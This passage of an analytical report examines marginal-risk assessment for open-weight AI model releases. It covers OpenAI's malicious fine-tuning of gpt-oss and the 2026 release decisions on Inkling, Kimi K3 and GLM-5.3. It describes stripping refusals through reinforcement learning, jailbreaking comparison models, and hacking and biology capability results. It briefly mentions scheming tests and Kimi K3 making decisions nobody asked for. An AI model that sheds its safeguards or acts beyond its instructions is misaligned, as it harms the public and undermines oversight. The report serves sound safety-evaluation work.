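In the example, the reported difference is 10 − (20 − 5) = −5. If both gaps had been 20, the testers would have reported the correct difference of 10 despite badly underestimating both models. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore be accurate even with weak elicitation, as long as the elicitation is equally weak for both models.

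Testers often won't put equal effort into drawing out the capabilities of the new model and the existing one. By the time a developer tests a new model, users may have had months to find good prompts and build software for the existing one. The developer also has little incentive to push its own model hard if a low score allows it to release the model. Both problems can lead to an underestimate of marginal risk. Testers can also overestimate it if they build special software for the new model but take the competitor's score from an old report.

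Small differences in setup can change a comparison, and so can the scoring method. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a custom prompt from the developer for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On one stage of CTI-REALM, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median open-weight model led the median closed model by 0.63 to 0.43. With the metrics proposed in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), the closed models led by 0.70 to 0.63.

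Using the same setup for both models can still make the comparison unfair if it suits one of them better. Testers should give both models the same budget of money, time and expertise, look for the best setup for each, and report both searches. If the baseline is an open-weight model, they can fine-tune both models. They usually can't fine-tune a competitor's closed model, which is another reason to prefer an open-weight baseline.

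### How long the added risk lasts

Marginal risk also depends on when attackers would otherwise get a similar model. Suppose a release would add 10 units of harm a month, and without it a competitor would publish an equally capable and usable model in six months. The release then adds 60 units in total, even if people keep their copies for years. Withholding the model would give defenders those six months to prepare.

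The developer has to forecast what the competitor will do. If the competitor is equally likely to take six months or two years, the expected added harm is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 240 = 150. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could lead every company to act recklessly because it expects the others to. A release may also prompt a competitor to publish sooner, in which case the competitor's model isn't an independent reason for the release.

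Different attackers would also have to wait for different lengths of time. In Commey's mathematical model, each group gets a substitute after a random delay. If a release gives a group a capability worth q, then after t years it has added an expected:

q × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so it waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who might steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year the release has added 39% of q for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, it has added nearly all of q.

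The claim that bad actors will get the capability anyway is therefore most convincing for foreign intelligence services and least convincing for amateurs. The rates in Commey's model are not estimated from data, and the model also allows for cases in which withholding the weights is better.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

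AISI gave the models 70 short tasks. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then found the earlier closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

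AISI also tested the models on the same 32-step network attack that it later used for Kimi K3, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, so the lag depends on the open-weight model and the task.

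AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' abilities and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, so the true lag may be shorter. The estimate also doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Other evidence points to a lag of months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but closer to a model from December 2025 in overall ability, which suggests a general lag of about six months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of hacking tasks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since solved some too. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues put the lag on prominent general benchmarks at less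 than a year.

These figures estimate how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how long another open-weight model will take to match it, which can be much less time. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was better at hacking, on 27 July. If Z.AI had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers able to run Kimi K3 would have waited about six weeks for something better. Those without the hardware for Kimi K3 would have waited longer.

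### Fixed dates, caps and disclosure

Measuring risk against a fixed reference date would make risk creep visible. But it would soon become unworkable as a rule for individual releases, because once published models exceed the limit, every similar model would fail, including those that add no further risk. It would work better as a measure that regulators or researchers update regularly and use to decide when total risk has grown too much.

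A cap on the total increase would turn that measure into a rule. If the cap were 20% above the risk in a reference year and each release raised the existing risk by 4%, four releases would fit under the cap and a fifth would not. Somebody would have to decide which four to allow. Allowing them first come, first served would give developers a reason to publish early and test less.

A cap also requires estimating total risk, which the marginal approach was partly meant to avoid. Some industries set absolute limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Such limits depend on long records of failures, and total risk can still grow as people fly more. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for AI, but the budget limits the risk contributed by the components of an AI system, so it would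 not by itself stop risk from building up across many developers' models.

For open weights, a cap would have to apply across borders. Commey notes that US controls on chip exports may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Each release would also count against the cap until defences improved or the model became obsolete.

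The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise safety standards at least as strict as the industry's prevailing level and share information about their safeguards. Sharing information is the more useful part, because the promised minimum would fall if standards fell across the industry.

Disclosure is the easiest fix to adopt because a developer can start without waiting for its competitors. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or post-AI baseline and be more open about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

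Stating the baseline is useful only if readers can also see how the model compares with a different baseline. The developer in the opening example could report that its model adds 40 successes per 100 over the 2023 baseline and 3 over the best published open-weight model. Readers would then know that this release adds little, although the total has risen a lot since 2023. The developer should also describe the elicitation used for each model and say which groups of attackers would gain a capability they could not get elsewhere. These disclosures would not prevent a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but nobody could enforce a cap without them.

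## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Beforehand, its researchers ran a worst-case test by training a private copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They judged the result partly by marginal risk, comparing the copy with models that people could already download.

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reported the experiments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used the results.

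### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer privately trains its own model for harmful tasks to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They applied it to biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left it out because gpt-oss was well short of a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

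OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised training material and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker could spend about as much on modifying gpt-oss-120b as it cost to train. The training took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

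The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the outputs that score well. Here the program rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell almost to zero, and the model kept its ability to answer general science questions.

They then trained the model in each domain. For biology, they taught it to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had already found that browsing substantially raised biology scores. They also trained it on biology questions from public and internal collections. In early runs, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers made extra training material for that skill.

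OpenAI tested hacking with 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Wei and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder the same kind of exercise. The model had a command line with standard security tools and could search the web, except for sites that gave away the solutions.

### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it.

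One of the four main tests used multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. ProtocolQA tested the ability to fix errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, did the same with unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves. The last test required long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon.

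| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' combined 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Behind | Clearly ahead of all three | Below 36.4% |
| Long answers | Behind | Too close to call | Above roughly 20% |

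The model came closest to the human experts on tacit knowledge. The experts' combined score of 80% is based on the answers that most of them chose. An individual expert who did better than four-fifths of the others scored 63%, and every model scored higher than that. According to Zhang, the best models came within five percentage points of the combined score.

The reports differ on whether gpt-oss beat o3 on this test. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead, but OpenAI ranks o3 first in the model card, and Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The study used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss than the card did, which may explain the difference. A gap of about one point in either direction is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

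The long-answer test shows why the researchers had to remove the refusals. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual. An attacker might get around this limit by pairing gpt-oss with a model that can read images.

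Using more computing power at test time did not raise the model's score on the tacit-knowledge test. The researchers had the model answer each question many times independently and took the most common answer.

### Results in hacking

Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. On professional-level exercises, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model three points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, no model succeeded without help.

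Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, which made little difference in the hacking exercises. The original gpt-oss never refused these exercises. Even after training, the model did not try to search the web in 74% of its attempts, and a search helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

The researchers also trained the model on successful attempts by another OpenAI model, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of the additional methods raised the score by more than four points.

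They then estimated how far sheer repetition would get an attacker, using this formula for the percentage of exercises that a model solves at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α adjusts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a 2% chance per attempt becomes 87% over 100 attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, and the chance is about 18%. Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

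The reasons the model failed make this result less reassuring. It misjudged time limits, made mistakes when calling its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues attribute these failures to weaknesses in general abilities, which OpenAI had already trained heavily, rather than in hacking skills. But better software around a model can sometimes correct such weaknesses, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers acknowledge that their software was simple, and that other teams had improved hacking results by having one model plan the work and delegate parts of it to other models.

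### What decided the release

OpenAI concluded from these results that even a skilled attacker could not fine-tune gpt-oss to High capability, the level at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. It also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

The case for the conclusion about High capability is a chain of comparisons:

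fine-tuned gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High

The left-hand comparison held on average, though it may have failed by one point on tacit knowledge. The right-hand comparison came from OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, and its margin was narrow in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI later found that o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, so the judgement no longer depended on a single test. Still, the month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

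To assess marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the other open-weight models before and after malicious fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, and without web access, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often only slightly. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

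OpenAI does not say how it weighed these conclusions against each other, but the finding on High capability seems to have mattered more. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, formally endorsed only that finding. For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, so OpenAI had no measured comparison with other open-weight models. In the model card, OpenAI introduces the marginal comparison in biology as something it chose to check "even without reaching High capability". The comparison therefore looks like an extra check on a model that had already passed the threshold test, and OpenAI did not use it to justify releasing a model that had failed.

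Both conclusions involve a comparison with a world without gpt-oss. A model has high capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they would otherwise have. Added risk is harder to show for the marginal conclusion, because its baseline includes the help that novices can already get from other open-weight models.

That baseline changed during the tests. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. After other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that, given their progress, gpt-oss did not significantly raise the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing a little earlier, the same model might have looked like a larger advance, though the conclusion about High capability would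 have been the same.

Wallace and colleagues saw the danger of risk creep, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Unequal treatment of the comparison models

The comparison models did not get the same elicitation as gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and in OpenAI's main biology tests they ran the other open-weight models without web access, though they used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals. To estimate what browsing could add, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1. SecureBio also tested R1-0528 with a browser.

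Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst the other models could do. This error probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. If the same fine-tuning had raised R1-0528's score on SecureBio's tests by five points, for example, the three-to-five-point lead would have disappeared. The finding that gpt-oss added little capability is therefore stronger than it would be if the researchers had fine-tuned only the other models.

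The same error makes the study a poor guide to total risk. The study did not measure what malicious fine-tuning would do to Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. If either had come close to the High threshold, gpt-oss would have added even less risk, but the public would already have been in more danger than the scores suggest.

Test scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16. Wallace and colleagues based their estimate of marginal risk only on scores, and they acknowledge that ease of running or fine-tuning a model could also matter.

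### The outside reviews

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. They saw a draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, a smaller closed model. They also had an hour to question the researchers.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training material on faulty laboratory procedures, built TroubleshootingBench, reported refusals separately from other failures and tried stronger software for hacking. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

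OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- **Run every test with software that makes several attempts and picks the best.** OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain from repeating everything.
- **Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High.** The reviewer's concern was that it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.
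- **Compare open and closed models with refusals counted as zero.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless questions, so the result would reveal little about real misuse.

The reply about software is the least convincing, because an attacker can keep working on the software for years after release. Keeping ProtocolQA was reasonable, but it also helped keep models below the threshold, since o3 had fallen short on that test.

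METR made 17 of the recommendations and called six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out all of the urgent ones except a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, but without the thresholds they can't tell how far either model was from High.

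The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

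METR also points out a danger outside its remit. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then develop further. This is a serious omission for an open-weight model.

### What stronger elicitation might have found

No later study appears to have drawn substantially more dangerous capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. That is weak evidence that OpenAI found the maximum, since few researchers have both a budget like OpenAI's and a reason to spend it on a model that newer ones soon surpassed.

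Wallace and colleagues list several ways their testing may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not continue the model's original training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They suspect this could increase harmful capabilities more than reinforcement learning does, because many of those capabilities depend on combining knowledge.

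The choice of training method can also greatly change the result. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for hacking, compares two models that different developers built from the same open-weight Qwen model. The original Qwen model solved 19.68% of one set of capture-the-flag exercises, while the two models built from it solved 23.40% and 4.79%. If OpenAI's method suited gpt-oss poorly, a different one might have made it more capable. OpenAI tried a few alternatives for hacking, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

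Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues repeated parts of the method in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the largest about 800 times the size of the smallest. The difference in dangerous capability between the protected and unprotected versions grew with model size. Removing the safeguards from gpt-oss made little difference to its hacking ability, but a developer therefore can't assume the same would be true of a much larger model.

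In 2026, the American company Thinking Machines came closest to repeating OpenAI's test on a new release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then compared them with existing open-weight models. The company does not describe any extra training in biology or hacking, which was the more demanding part of OpenAI's test.

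OpenAI's study also tested only one level of attacker resources. One expensive fine-tuning run cannot show whether an amateur could get most of the same result for a few hundred dollars. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* calls the study a useful starting point but notes that researchers still poorly understand how risk rises with an attacker's resources. To find out, testers would have to repeat the fine-tuning at several budgets, perhaps from $100 to $10 million, and see where the scores begin to climb.

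### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The gpt-oss scores date from 2025, and open-weight models can now do much more, most clearly in hacking. gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. AISI used a different network from OpenAI's five, so the results are not directly comparable, but a model that gets this far through a long attack is clearly well beyond gpt-oss.

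A SecureBio speaker reports in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that AI models have overtaken human experts on many biology tests, and that many of these tests are now too easy to tell the best models apart. The talk covers AI models in general, but open-weight models are probably not far behind, since CAISI's tests suggest that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by about six months in overall ability when it came out.

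A developer repeating OpenAI's study today would therefore need harder biology tests and much stronger comparison models. A new model could far exceed gpt-oss and still add little to what people can already download, but it would be less likely to stay below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach that threshold, and developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

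## Release decisions in 2026: Inkling, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, three developers published the weights of large models within seven weeks. Thinking Machines judged its Inkling models by marginal risk. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on the date it had promised at launch. Z.AI held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking.

| Model | First public access | Weights published | Developer's reason for the interval |
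|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 15 July | No interval |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | Technical preparation |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | Safety evaluation |

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling's full weights on Hugging Face on 15 July and opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, its customisation service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It also previewed a lighter model, Inkling-Small, and promised to release its weights after testing. Both models were public by 31 July, when Thinking Machines explained its decisions.

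Neither model was among the most capable in the world. The company therefore mainly applied the marginal-risk standard with a post-AI baseline, asking whether the release would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

The company's own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. A second set of tests covered a broad range of harmful requests. A third used harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. The company found the results of all three sets in line with those of other open-weight models.

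Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognises tests |
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's own rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |

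The company also fine-tuned the models to find out the worst they could do. It concluded from all this evidence that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Some of these tests have little bearing on whether to publish the weights. Scale AI and Handshake AI studied how the model responds to ordinary users, which matters, but anyone who downloads Inkling can train its refusals away. FAR.AI's work and the fine-tuning study are more relevant to attackers. The company describes no extra training in biology or hacking, so its conclusion is better supported for attackers who only remove the safeguards than for those who also train the model for the task. "In line with other open-weight models" is also vague, since it could refer to the best of them or the average, and marginal risk depends on the best.

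Thinking Machines wrote that finding a model doesn't advance the dangerous-capability frontier is "important but not sufficient". This frontier is the most that any open-weight model can already do in a dangerous field. If Inkling is behind it, an attacker who runs the best existing model gains little by switching, but someone who can't run that model or get it to do what they want may still gain a lot. The company therefore also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful capability meaningfully easier to use.

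OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's inability to read images as a limit on its use in a laboratory, but a novice could show a model like Inkling a photograph of a failed experiment. Inkling-Small also needed its own assessment because more people can run a lighter model, even if it scores lower.

Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

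### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July through its website, apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the interval, it was working out technical details with the companies that would run the model and with maintainers of open-source software. The launch post, published under Moonshot's product brand, Kimi (2026), covers coding, chip design, office work and video editing. It lists three limitations: unstable output if other software fails to return the model's earlier reasoning, a tendency to make decisions that nobody asked for, and a worse user experience than the best closed models. The post contains nothing about tests for misuse.

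Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They take up 1.56 terabytes. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), bears the same date. Its abstract does not mention safety, but the report includes hacking tests, according to a summary by arxiviq in *Kimi K3*. The model found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It did much worse at turning flaws into attacks, and produced no working exploit in 75% of the tasks that required gaining higher privileges through an operating system's kernel.

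According to the summary, these failures happened because the model couldn't finish an attack after getting the pieces it needed, chose a poor strategy against the system's defences, got stuck while debugging, or submitted its work without checking it. Better software around the model could plausibly reduce the last two problems, so attackers may do better than this result suggests. Moonshot also published the report too late for outsiders to question the tests before the release.

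UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights came out. It included ExploitBench, a hacking test that uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model scores points for how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to running code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

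In the other test, the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it in the institutes' earlier tests, and the two most capable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can complete the attack, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

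The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Criminals with an account could therefore have used it for hacking before 27 July, but Moonshot could still watch for them and block their access. The company gave up that protection when it published the weights.

These results are preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of hacking tests, and they did not cover biology. The simulated network was designed with a route to the end, and it had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Irregular also found a clear improvement over GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 solved some of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attacks where GLM-5.2 had solved none. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

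### A baseline that moved twice

After 27 July, Kimi K3 became the new reference point for developers that compare their models with the best published open-weight model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated at the launch that the model had cut the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Other developers soon included Kimi K3 in their safety tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested it on the same 88 safety tasks as its own family of six open models.

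A hypothetical example shows the effect on capability tests. A model scores 36% on ExploitBench, and the rule is that a release may exceed the best published model by at most 5 points. In early July the best published model was GLM-5.2, at 24%, so the new model would have exceeded it by 12 points and failed. At the start of August the best was Kimi K3, at 32%, so the same model would have exceeded it by 4 points and passed. By September it would have been 18 points behind GLM-5.3, which scored 54%.

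GLM-5.3's own release had to meet the August baseline. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known kinds of flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting browser flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: exploits within 2 hours, out of 869 | 29 | 36 | 105 |
| ExploitGym: exploits within 6 hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 |

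Z.AI produced the figures for GLM-5.3 itself, but its ExploitBench figures for the two older models nearly match those from UK AISI and CAISI, which makes the comparison more credible. GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than Kimi K3 at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that the model still trailed the best closed models in exploitation.

Part of GLM-5.3's lead on ExploitGym comes from speed. Z.AI adjusted the time limits for how fast each model produces text, using 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could produce nearly three times as much text in the same period. The token budgets are similar when GLM-5.3 has two hours (about 830,000 tokens) and Kimi K3 has six (about 860,000). With those budgets, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70, so GLM-5.3 still leads by about 50%. Z.AI's time limits are reasonable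 because attackers benefit from a faster model, but a test that uses them measures something different from a test with equal token budgets.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. Customers could already use the model through Z.AI's coding subscription, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

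During those two weeks, Z.AI evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.AI delayed only the weights and gave subscribers access to GLM-5.3 from the start, so it never limited the model to trusted defenders the way Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview.

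By the time of the announcement, Z.AI knew that GLM-5.3 could find software vulnerabilities. It reported that the model had found more than 2,400 in 269 software projects, many of medium or high severity, including one in code written four decades ago. The company wrote in the model card that the model's hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected" as it scaled up the last phase of training.

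That last phase produced all of the improvement, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. A tester running GLM-5.2 as shipped in June would have measured 24% on ExploitBench. About two months later, Z.AI had trained the same base model to score 54%. This is strong evidence that a developer's tests of a model as shipped can miss most of what further training could add. It doesn't prove that criminals could have done the same with the June weights, because few attackers have Z.AI's training data, staff or computing power.

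Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that, according to Li Zixuan of Z.AI, the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced hacking ability. The licence lets users run, fine-tune and sell services based on the model. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to outsiders. That clause could affect a large cloud company but not a criminal who downloads the weights.

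The model card describes the model's abilities but gives no results from the two-week review, so readers can't tell whether the partners found new dangers during the delay or whether Z.AI changed the model in response. Hugging Face's page for the model has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, so any danger the review missed is now widely distributed.

### How a staged release buys information

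In a staged release, a developer replaces the single decision to publish with several smaller ones. After each stage it can widen access, wait, or go back a step. Only the last stage is irreversible, so the developer can learn from the earlier ones while it can still change its decision. Thinking Machines proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at every step, and names monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders as possible stages.

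Developers can learn something different from each stage. Vetted security experts can show what skilled people are able to do with the model, and can start fixing the flaws the model finds. A monitored API shows what a much wider group tries to do with it, though only with the safeguards in place. With hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on the developer's computers, so the developer can see what they add to it and can stop them. This stage is the closest to an open release, so it partly makes up for the weakness of an ordinary API trial.

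Thinking Machines already had a fine-tuning service, Tinker, but it opened Inkling there on the day it published the weights, so it could not learn from customers' fine-tuning before deciding to release them. Staged release was rare before 2026. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the technical reports they examined.

The interval between a model's launch and the release of its weights can inform the release decision only if someone runs tests during it and the developer is prepared to change its plans. Kimi K3's eleven-day interval could have served as a stage in a staged release. UK AISI and CAISI produced relevant results in that time, but Moonshot had set the interval aside for technical work and kept to its release date. Z.AI used its interval to test GLM-5.3, although it had announced the length in advance. A fixed date reassures customers but also puts pressure on the developer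 to release the weights before resolving a worrying result. It would be better to announce the tests the model has to pass and an expected date.

Two weeks also gives defenders little time. The maintainers of 269 software projects would have to check and fix the reported flaws, and users would then have to install the fixes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without safeguards. A longer stage would extend that window for a given model, provided nobody else publishes an equally capable one in the meantime. Thinking Machines adds that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

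### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a group of technology companies released an open letter, organised by Microsoft, urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia and Meta also backed it, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI*. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic declined to sign the letter and came under pressure for it (Quartz, 2026).

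Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against companies that use the outputs of other companies' models on an industrial scale to train their own, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

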